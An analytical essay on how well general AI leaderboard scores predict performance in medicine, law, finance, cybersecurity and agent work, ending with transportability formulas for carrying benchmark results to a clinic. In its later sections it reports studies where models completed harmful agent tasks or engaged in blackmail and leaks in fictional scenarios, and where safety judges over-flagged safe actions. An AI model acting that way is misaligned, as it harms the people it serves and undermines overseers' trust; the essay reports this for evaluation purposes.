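| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 23.0 | 41.9 | +18.9 |
| Its conversations about handling uncertainty | 25.1 | 50.1 | +25.0 |
| Its conversations that call for asking for more information | 22.9 | 47.3 | +24.4 |
| HealthBench Professional (525 conversations with clinicians) | 37.9 | 50.2 | +12.3 |
| MedQA | 93.1 | 94.4 | +1.3 |
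| GPQA Diamond | 80.3 | 83.5 | +3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.1 | 85.9 | +0.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.9 | 88.2 | −2.7 |

Scores on six general benchmarks, including the last three in the table, fell by an average of 0.3 points. In terms of the factor model, general ability hardly changed and specific ability rose a great deal. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B overtook two much larger commercial models, Claude Opus 5 (38.3) and GPT-5.6 Sol (38.6).

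But much of the improvement came from writing longer answers, which tend to meet more of the criteria. To correct for length on the Hard set, HealthBench subtracts about 7.8 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters. After the correction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2, Claude Opus 5 scored 32.0, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and Gemma scored 18.5. KMed-31B dropped from first to third, and the gain from medical training fell from 18.9 points to 6.8.

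A scoring rule that rewards length favors long-winded models, so it lacks measurement invariance. The training also rewarded KMed-31B for meeting lists of criteria, which is how HealthBench scores answers, so some of the remaining gain may come from practice for the test. Practice probably does not explain all of the gain, because the training specifically taught the model to ask for missing information and to question mistaken premises, and both are useful in a clinic.

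NAVER gave the same kind of training to a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, and its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 35.6 to 50.1. This time general scores rose too, with a gain of 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond. Medical training may therefore sometimes improve general ability, as the "deep" view of benchmark scores would predict, but a buyer can't count on medical and general scores rising together.

### Exams and consultations

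NAVER also tested nine general models in their reasoning modes on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions and on HealthBench, which measures performance in medical conversations. The models ranked in much the same order on all four exams, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between exams. The exams predicted HealthBench scores less well, with an average correlation of 0.35 for HealthBench Professional and 0.07 for HealthBench Hard.

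Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most extreme case, came first on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the exams, but last on HealthBench Hard. It scored 71.3% on MedXpertQA, nine points ahead of Claude Opus 5, and 23.1 on HealthBench Hard, where Opus scored 42.3. Because the sample has only nine models, removing Gemini alone raises the rank correlation between the two tests from −0.07 to 0.33. These HealthBench scores are also not corrected for response length, so part of the disagreement between the tests may reflect differences in how much the models write.

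Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution about strong agreement between medical benchmarks. If four medical exams measure much the same ability, a buyer who sees one model top all four has little more evidence that it would give good advice than if it had topped only one. A general index made up largely of exam-like questions probably wouldn't be better evidence. Arena might be, since its voters judge conversations, but the NOHARM correlations can't establish that.

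Tests with open-ended cases can also rank the same models differently. Yan and colleagues compared four older models on LiveMedBench and HealthBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked third on HealthBench, well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but narrowly first on LiveMedBench. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.4, although four models are too few to conclude much from it.

### Order, size and adequacy in medicine

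Large leaderboard gaps predict the order of models on medical tasks reasonably well. *MedSafe-Dx*, a newer benchmark, tests whether a model flags the patients who need prompt attention without flagging the others. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, it consists of 900 synthetic patients, 640 of whom have a serious condition. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* gives scores for 20 models, from 73.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 down to −116.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that scored lower than it would have by flagging everyone. The gap between these two models is large enough that most people could guess which is better at triage without a medical benchmark.

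The order at the top is much less clear. Cortico, which builds clinical software, couldn't distinguish Claude Opus 5.5's score from those of the next four models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.1 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, the reverse of their order on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fifth with 68.5, although it came last of nine models on HealthBench Hard, so a poor result on one medical task doesn't rule out a good result on another.

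The size claim holds up poorly in medicine, because the size of a gap depends heavily on how people score and use the models. Without their long reasoning stage, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are 0.3 points apart on HealthBench Hard before the correction for length, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 9.2 points after it. On HealthBench Professional, Opus leads by 5.6 points before the correction and trails by 1.3 after it. A doctor with 30 seconds to read the answer might reasonably prefer a different model than a doctor with ten minutes would.

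Access to reference material also changes the gap. On LiveMedBench cases from January 2026, GPT-5.2 led the small open model Qwen3-14B by 28.2 points without retrieval. When Yan and colleagues let the models retrieve medical sources, GPT-5.2 gained only 0.3 points and Qwen3-14B gained 6.8, so the lead shrank to 21.7. Retrieval also moved Baichuan M3 from slightly ahead of Grok 4.1 to slightly behind it. A clinic that plans to connect a model to its own guidelines should therefore test the model with those guidelines connected.

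None of this evidence justifies concluding from a general score that a model is good enough for medical use. The best tool on NOHARM could still have caused severe harm in 29 of every 1,000 such consultations, and the worst model in 246. Wu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of harm in real clinics. Their grader often counts a step as missing if the answer only implies it, and in practice a doctor decides whether to act on the advice, as their separate randomized study of physicians illustrates. But every model also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should have made no difference, and real cases include many irrelevant details.

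Whether 2.9% is good enough depends on the alternative available to the patient. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following any model's advice. A rural clinic whose patients wait months for a specialist might reasonably accept a tool that a hospital with specialists on site would reject.

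## Evidence from law, finance, cybersecurity and agents

Law and finance have many professional benchmarks, but unlike NOHARM in medicine, none of the main ones seems to have a published rank correlation with a general index. The evidence in these fields mostly shows which models rank first. Research on cybersecurity and agents is more informative, partly because it includes tasks on which more capable models don't necessarily perform better.

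### Law and finance

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 legal and finance professionals write 1,100 questions of the kind they or their clients would ask. Each question came with 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10, so an answer could lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, for example. A language model graded 20 models' answers. The best language-model graders agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

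GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro came first in both finance and law. A buyer guided by general reputation would have shortlisted them anyway, but might not have expected Grok 4 Fast, a low-cost model, to come next. On the hardest questions, the top scores were only 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law.

Models with similar total scores had different strengths. In law, Grok 4 Fast was by far the best at disclosing risks and ethical problems, while GPT-5 beat it by more than 10% on procedural correctness. For a firm worried about missed filing steps, the procedural score is more relevant than the total. Tools also affected the ranking, as o3 overtook GPT-5 on the hardest questions when Akyürek and colleagues gave three of the models web search.

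GPT-5 also led the test in *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), with 67.0% on 400 cases from investment banking, consulting, corporate law and primary care. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested eight agents on 480 long tasks from banking, consulting and law, using office files and software. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0%, ahead of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most buyers would have expected Pro to beat Flash, which Google sells as the faster, cheaper alternative. But with one attempt at each task, a score of 24% has a margin of error of nearly four points, so Flash's lead over its closest rivals may be due to chance.

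The top AI models often score close together on professional tests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as little as three percentage points separate the top 15 models on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. On a test of a few hundred questions, luck could produce differences that small, so a law firm could hardly rely on the ranking to choose among them.

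In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how models would rank on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. This is the closest thing to a direct test of general scores. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*).

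Wan and colleagues used a language model to write 50 questions for each of 43 of these occupations. Models' ranks on these questions had an average correlation of 0.67 with their ranks on GDPval for the same occupation. In most comparisons, the questions predicted GDPval ranks at least as well as general benchmarks, though two of the nine comparisons were not statistically significant. This suggests that general benchmarks typically had a correlation of 0.67 or less.

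At a correlation of 0.67, a model that leads by one standard deviation has about a 74% chance of doing better on the target task. Wan and colleagues tested only ten models, mostly inexpensive ones, so the correlation is imprecise. The 95% interval for a single occupation would run from about 0.07 to 0.91.

Another of their results is more favorable to general scores. They compared 20 work activities that appear often in public records of chatbot use with 20 that don't, and model rankings on the two sets had an average correlation of 0.86. Under the "contingent" view of benchmark scores, we would expect less agreement if developers mostly train for what people already ask. But the same pipeline generated all the questions and language models graded all the answers, so a writing style that the graders score highly could raise a model's rank on both sets.

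### The cybersecurity audit

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They tested ten models, four of them built for security work. In a principal component analysis, the first component explained 95.25% of the variance in scores, a larger share than in any of the general analyses.

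Yet two pairs of very similar tasks ranked the models differently. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and to attribute attacks to known groups. Kendall's τ-b, a version of τ that allows for ties, was only 0.29 between the two severity rankings and 0.24 between the two attribution rankings. Ten models make 45 pairs of models, so without ties, 29 and 28 of those pairs would be in the same order on both tests. Unrelated rankings would give 22.5 on average, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

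Both findings can be true because a component is judged by how much of the spread in scores it captures, while τ-b gives every pair of models equal weight, however close their scores. Suppose nine models score between 68% and 72% on two tests, in unrelated orders, and a tenth scores 10% on both. The correlation between the scores will be about 0.99 because the tenth model accounts for nearly all the spread. But τ-b will be only about 0.2 because the tests reliably agree only on the nine pairs that include the tenth model. For a buyer choosing among the other nine, scores on one test would not help predict scores on the other.

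If both results describe the same data, the scores in the audit must be bunched in some such way, because jointly normal scores could not produce both. Each standardized task has a variance of 1, so a component that explains 95.25% of the variance in 23 tasks leaves 1.09 unexplained. If the scores were jointly normal, values of 0.29 and 0.24 would imply ordinary correlations of about 0.44 and 0.37. One component must leave at least 1 − r unexplained in two tasks with correlation r, so these four tasks alone would leave at least about 1.19 unexplained, which is more than the 1.09 left across all 23.

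The audit's wording also allows a simpler explanation of the 95%. Berriche and colleagues describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and say that they standardized the columns. If that is literally what they did, the 95% would measure how much the same tasks are hard for all the models, and would not show which model is better. But they interpret it as a measure of the models' strength.

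They attribute the disagreement between similar tests largely to scoring rules. For example, APT28 and Fancy Bear are names for the same group of hackers. One test gives credit for such aliases, while the other scores answers strictly. One test of vulnerability ratings also drops unreadable answers from the total, so a model can raise its score by failing to give a readable answer.

Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions about the root causes of vulnerabilities. Both were correct, so it scored 100%. With a standard procedure for running and scoring the models, it scored 70.9%. GPT-5.4's score on another benchmark was too low because the benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), while the service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, but GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because letters in the error messages happened to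 match some of the answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

These faults are an extreme violation of measurement invariance, because the same software greatly lowers one model's score and leaves another's unaffected. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a 100-question computer security exam, the rank correlation between the original and standardized rankings was −0.47, and all four specialized security models fell by three to seven places. A security team using the original ranking might have chosen one of them because of a quirk in the scoring software.

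The standardized ranking may not be right, because it relies on a language model to interpret answers and on some debatable choices. But it shows that a general leaderboard and a specialized test sometimes disagree because the specialized test is broken, rather than because the models differ in a specific ability.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by months. If general benchmark scores perfectly predicted cybersecurity performance, the lag would be the same on general and cybersecurity benchmarks.

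Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index built for cybersecurity, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October.

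The two figures differ in timing as well as subject. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, after the cybersecurity analysis. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Epoch AI also measured an average general lag of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, from January to May 2026, which is a closer comparison.

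The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched only a model almost seven months old. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, so lags this long also occur outside cybersecurity.

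| Source | Date in 2026 | Task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry | October | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

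The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, but perhaps only on long tasks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If the model lost track of the plan, the extra lag might appear on any long task, including legal or financial ones.

General indexes may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The difference could come from leaked questions, training aimed at well-known tests, or private benchmarks covering harder kinds of work.

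Developers can also lower a specific ability on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before releasing its weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model still scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. A security team that chose the second-ranked model on that index to test its own defenses would have chosen one that its developer had weakened at this task.

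### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

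Fable 5.2 also has the highest general score of these models, with 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An earlier issue reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first in October, just ahead of two models with 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
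|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 174 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | Above 166 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | Above 166 | 53 |

Epoch AI's index matched the ranking on the freelance projects, with the best model first and the other two tied. The Artificial Analysis index also put the best model first, but it scored Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra five points apart even though they did equally well on the projects. The comparison covers only three models, so it is weak evidence of how well either index predicts performance on this work.

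A buyer could not have predicted from either index that Fable 5.2 would succeed about twice as often as its rivals. Its lead on the Epoch index was at most about seven points. That index uses an S-shaped curve to relate a model's ability to its test score, so the difference in ability that separates 21% from 41.3% on a hard test would separate 90% from 96% on an easier test with the same slope. A company with easy projects would therefore notice much less difference between the models. If its projects were like those in the hard test, even the best model would fall short of a professional on almost six in ten.

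### The model and the software around it

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined whether agent leaderboards rank models or only these combinations. They analyzed 22 benchmarks and calculated reliability, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being compared. For models, the formula is

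M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts))

Here M is the variance between models, T is how much models differ in which tasks they do better on, S is how much they differ in which scaffolds they do better with, and E is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ts) but does not change S/s. If M and S were both 1 and the benchmark used two scaffolds, reliability could not exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks.

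Rankings of fixed combinations of model and software had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while the reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. A company can therefore trust a combination's place on that benchmark if it buys exactly that combination, but often can't rely on a model's place if it plans to put the model into its own software. In the data, unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

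Their results also give a reason to use general indexes. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings across diverse agent tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. A buyer with an unusual agent task is probably better off with a broad agent index than with a single agent benchmark that looks only slightly more relevant.

### Judging unsafe behavior

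A company might use one model to flag dangerous actions by another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on R-Judge, which has 571 records of agents' actions, 52.7% of them unsafe. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge but only 0.16 with specificity, the share of safe records correctly judged safe.

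Specificity is the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A model can raise its specificity just by labeling fewer records unsafe. If it labeled every record safe, its specificity would be a perfect 1, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5 because it would catch no unsafe records. Balanced accuracy therefore depends on how well a model distinguishes safe records from unsafe ones, which seems to improve with general ability, while specificity depends heavily on how readily the model labels records unsafe, which need not change as general ability improves.

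Four of the models show the difference. The shares of unsafe records caught follow from the other two columns.

| Model | Specificity | Unsafe records caught | Balanced accuracy | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 66.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 30.4% |

GPT-4.1 and o3-mini have the same balanced accuracy, but in a company's use GPT-4.1 would interrupt 39% of safe actions, while o3-mini would miss 45% of unsafe ones. Mistral-Nemo has a higher specificity than GPT-4.1, despite having far less scientific knowledge, because it flags actions less readily.

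R-Judge's official metric, F1, also hides this difference. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five all do better than guessing.

The contrast between 0.71 and 0.16 persisted when Wang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn. Results from small samples were much less stable. Among the first nine models they tested, the correlation between MMLU and specificity was 0.85, so stopping there would have led to the opposite conclusion.

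They also ran AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, scored as the safest of 18. But the score measures how much of the harmful task an agent completes, without separating refusal from failure. An agent that lacks the skill to commit fraud therefore looks as safe as one that refuses, and it may become less safe when its developer makes it more competent.

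### Advice that people can't safely follow

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice. In one, a teenager in North Korea asks about a suspicious device, and models recommended telling the local authorities. A language model scored 15 models' answers from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether the person could do what the model suggested, which the paper calls Capability, and whether following the advice would be safe.

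Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't follow capability. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the feasibility of its advice, but 0.09 points lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol gave by far the most feasible advice, scoring 4.17, but its safety score of 3.08 was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 3.11 on feasibility and 3.06 on safety.

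However, their conclusion is too strong for the full set of models. Across all 15, the published feasibility and safety scores have a correlation of 0.92, because the four weakest models did badly on both. Among the eight models with the most feasible advice, the correlation is only 0.29. The narrower range of feasibility scores would by itself reduce the correlation from 0.92 to about 0.78, so the relationship may really flatten out among strong models. But with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.82. That includes 0.78, so the narrower range could still explain the whole drop.

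The paper also reports that better models have a wider gap between how caring their advice sounds and how safe it is. Some of the widening is arithmetic, because the models' tone scores span 2.6 points and their safety scores only 1.2. But the gap is still a practical problem, because readers could easily mistake a better tone for better advice. Feasibility and safety are both scores on this benchmark, so comparing them shows how two qualities of advice relate, and only indirectly how well a general leaderboard would predict either.

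### Ability and restraint

General scores predicted performance best when success meant getting more of a task done. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into one general score. Across 20 models, it had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated customer service for a shop. The freelance projects fit the same pattern. A model that plans further ahead and makes fewer mistakes will complete more of either kind of work, whatever the subject.

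The same general score had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 21 models, the interval runs from about −0.73 to −0.01, so the true relationship could be close to zero, but there is no sign that higher-scoring models behaved better. Results in these scenarios, in AgentHarm and on specificity depend on what a model declines to do or how easily it raises an alarm. Developers can change these behaviors without changing general ability much, as Moonshot apparently did with exploits. Even a large leaderboard gap is therefore likely to be little help to a buyer who needs a model to show restraint.

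Where the target task rewards ability, the leaderboard gap matters more for some kinds of work than others. Wan and colleagues found that models differed most on activities that involve instructing or advising people, and least on checking things and keeping records, including maintaining medical records and equipment inventories. A hospital buying a model to maintain its records might reasonably ignore the leaderboard and choose the cheapest model that passes the hospital's own test.

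## Carrying a result from the benchmark to the place of use

The model that scores highest on a benchmark may be the wrong choice for a clinic, even if the benchmark fairly tests exactly the work the clinic wants done, such as sorting patients' messages. The clinic's own messages may include more of the cases that model handles badly than the benchmark does.

Suppose model A correctly sorts 95% of routine messages and 60% of complex ones, while model B correctly sorts 92% and 70%. Their overall scores depend on the proportion of routine to complex messages.

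| Share of routine messages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the benchmark) | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 40% (the clinic) | 74.0% | 78.8% |

A scores higher than B on the benchmark but lower at the clinic because a smaller share of the clinic's messages are routine. A leads by 3 points on routine messages and trails by 10 on the rest, so if p is the share of routine messages, A's overall lead in points is 3p − 10(1 − p). This is zero when p is 10/13, or about 77%, so the clinic only needs to know whether its share is above or below that. If 60 of its last 100 messages were routine, the 95% interval for the share is about 50% to 70%, which is entirely below 77% and therefore favors B.

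A reversal like this can happen only if each model is better at some kind of case. If A led on both routine and complex messages, it would lead at every mix of the two. A buyer who can see scores for each kind of case should first check whether one model leads on all of them, since the case mix would then not affect the order claim.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, found a real example of a ranking that depends on the mix of tasks. On a benchmark that asks models to lay out text in a specified format, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of the easy tasks and 36% of the hard ones, and Mistral 7B on 80% and 45%. Llama would score higher overall if more than about 53% of the tasks were easy. But each group had only about 165 tasks, so Mistral's advantage on the hard ones could be due to chance. Difficulty was also defined by how well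 a set of language models had done, and a buyer couldn't easily sort its own requests that way.

### The transport formula

In *External Validity* (2014), the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim gave a mathematical form to transportability, the problem of carrying a result from one setting to another. They complain that researchers like to list threats to generalization, which makes them look prudent, but rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over, because that invites criticism.

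In their first example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. The researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The asterisk marks New York, x is the treatment, z is age and y is the outcome. For someone buying a model, x is the model, z is the kind of case and y is the result. P(y | do(x), z) is the model's score on each kind of case in the benchmark, and P\*(z) is the share of the buyer's cases that are of that kind. The clinic's scores of 74.0% and 78.8% come from this formula.

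The notation do(x) means that someone set x instead of just observing it. If a hospital already sends its hardest cases to model B, B may make more mistakes than A in the hospital's records even if B is better at every kind of case. A benchmark avoids this problem because every model gets the same cases.

To decide when the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They then add selection nodes, labeled S, which mark each place where the two settings might differ. The clinic's diagram looks like this:

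S → Z → Y ← X

The kind of case (Z) and the model (X) both affect the result (Y), and the settings differ in how often each kind of case occurs. The diagram's most important assumption is that each model does equally well on a given kind of case in both settings, which is why there is no arrow from S to Y.

The test is to delete any arrows into X, hold X and Z fixed, and check whether any open path still connects S to Y. If none does, Z is "S-admissible", and the formula is valid as long as the choice of model doesn't affect Z. In the clinic's diagram, the only path from S runs through Z, so the formula is valid. If the clinic had reason to add an arrow directly from S to Y, holding Z fixed would not block that path, and the formula would fail.

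For a buyer, this comes down to three conditions:

- **Measured features.** The buyer can sort cases, in both the benchmark and real use, by every feature that affects the results and differs in frequency between the two.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of case that comes up in use also appears in the benchmark.
- **Stability.** Each model gets the same results on each kind of case in both settings.

No statistical method can supply the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that someone has to know, at least roughly, where the two settings might differ. A clinic's staff may know this far better than the people who built the benchmark.

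### Sorting cases by the wrong feature

Reweighting by a proxy for the feature that matters can make a result less accurate. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers have recorded people's language proficiency instead of their age. Proficiency rises with age but does not itself affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers simply acquire their language skills younger, the two cities could have the same age distribution. The Los Angeles result would then apply to New York without adjustment, and reweighting it by proficiency would introduce an error.

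A clinic could make the same mistake with message length. Suppose every long message in the benchmark is complex and every short one is routine. At a second clinic, 60% of messages are long, mostly because an online form makes patients list their medications, but 80% are routine. Reweighting the benchmark results by length would predict that B leads by 78.8% to 74.0%, when A actually leads by 88.0% to 87.6%. Although the clinic would lose only 0.4 points by choosing B, it would underestimate B's score by about 9 points and A's by 14.

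The clinic would have to read some of the messages to find the problem, because counting long ones more carefully wouldn't reveal it. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when nobody has measured the underlying feature, the same data can fit two causal explanations that require different formulas.

Researchers can also have difficulty finding the right features. Zheng and Yang kept the original mix of subjects and difficulty when they rescored benchmarks, yet many near-ties between model families still reversed. These are the two features a benchmark is most likely to report, but other factors evidently also affect the order of two close models.

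### When the model changes the case

In a conversation, the model can affect what kind of case it ends up with. A patient with chest pain may not mention that the pain spreads to one arm unless the model asks. Pearl and Bareinboim cover this possibility with a version of the formula in which the mix depends on x:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

Suppose models A and B both give the right advice 90% of the time when the patient has mentioned the important symptom and 40% of the time otherwise. They would tie on a benchmark of written cases with a fixed share of complete histories. But if A gets patients to mention the symptom in 50% of conversations and B in 80%, A will be right 65% of the time and B 80%. The benchmark would miss this 15-point difference because its cases supply the information that B is better at getting.

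To use this version of the formula, the clinic would need to know how patients respond to each model. That requires letting real patients, or convincing substitutes, talk to both.

### Missing cases

If the benchmark omits a kind of case, the formula has no score to reweight for it. Without further assumptions, a buyer can then calculate only the worst and best possible results.

If 10% of the clinic's messages are in a language the benchmark doesn't cover, and B leads by 4.8 points on the rest, the covered messages contribute 0.9 × 4.8, or 4.3 points, to B's overall lead. On the others, B could in principle be right every time and A never, or the reverse, so the true gap lies between A leading by 5.7 points and B leading by 14.3. A 5-point lead on the covered cases guarantees an overall lead only if those cases make up more than 95% of the total.

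A reasonable assumption can narrow the range. If the clinic can defend the claim that the two models differ by at most 20 points in the missing language, B's overall lead must be between 2.3 and 6.3 points. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified throughout the range. Every value in this range favors B, so the clinic can choose it without knowing its exact lead. But if switching to B would be worthwhile only for a gain of at least five points, the clinic needs more evidence.

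A benchmark can also contain too few cases of a given kind. If 80% of its 500 messages are routine, only 100 are complex, and the clinic's estimate would depend heavily on those 100. If we treat the two models' results as independent, B's 4.8-point lead at the clinic has a standard error of about 4.1 points. With 300 complex messages out of 500, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

General leaderboards usually have a much worse problem than a missing language. A general leaderboard may contain no patients' messages, so there is nothing to reweight, and the bounds run from one model always being right to the other always being right. Anyone who uses such a leaderboard to choose a triage model is relying on the factor model instead, assuming that general ability carries over to unseen tasks and that specific abilities don't outweigh it.

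### Local records, rules and tools

A model's results on the same kind of case can change between settings because the information available to it differs. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of software for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, whose performance varied between hospitals. There was evidence that such software could use clues specific to a hospital instead of relying only on signs of disease. Software that did this would not meet the stability condition at a new hospital, even if the patients were identical.

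Rules vary by jurisdiction too, so a contract question that looks the same in two places can have different answers. A model may be much more accurate on one place's law than on the other's. Mukundan and colleagues also cite research in which language models invented legal information, with results that differed by court, by case and over time.

*Switching Contexts* (Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021), an early application of transportability to language software, shows how much results can change. It tested three programs that find the names of people, places and organizations in text, all trained on the same collection of news stories. The F1 scores below combine the share of names a program finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

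| Program | News | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 93.8 | 79.4 | 58.1 |
| Stanford | 88.8 | 66.3 | 47.1 |
| spaCy | 88.1 | 52.1 | 26.3 |

The order is the same in every column, but Stanford's lead over spaCy grows from less than one point on news to 14 on Wikipedia and 21 on Twitter. A user who needed a score of 80 would have found all three programs adequate for news but none for Twitter. The order also changes on the other two portions of the Twitter data, which none of the programs had learned from either. Stanford beat ELMo there by 5 and 15 points. These programs were much less capable than current models, so the sizes of the drops probably don't apply today.

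The clinic can calculate how far the scores can shift before B could lose its lead. If each model's score could be off by up to e points in either direction, the gap could be off by up to 2e, so B, which leads by 4.8 points, stays ahead as long as e is below 2.4. If the change of setting lowers both scores by the same amount, for example because of poor records, the gap doesn't change. This would affect the adequacy claim but not the order or size claims.

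In the formula, x is the whole system the benchmark tested, so changing a model's prompt, search tool or version strictly makes it a different x. Such a change can alter the gap between models. On LiveMedBench, for example, access to medical sources shrank GPT-5.2's lead over a small open model. A buyer could treat the new setup as the same system only with evidence that the change makes little difference, or at least affects both models equally.

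### A different outcome

The transport formula carries a single outcome from one setting to another, so it can't predict whether patients will recover from how often a model answers correctly. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the assumptions behind a medical benchmark into two groups. Task assumptions concern the conversations, such as who writes the questions and whether the model can ask for more information. Researchers can check these by comparing benchmark conversations with real ones, and then improve the benchmark.

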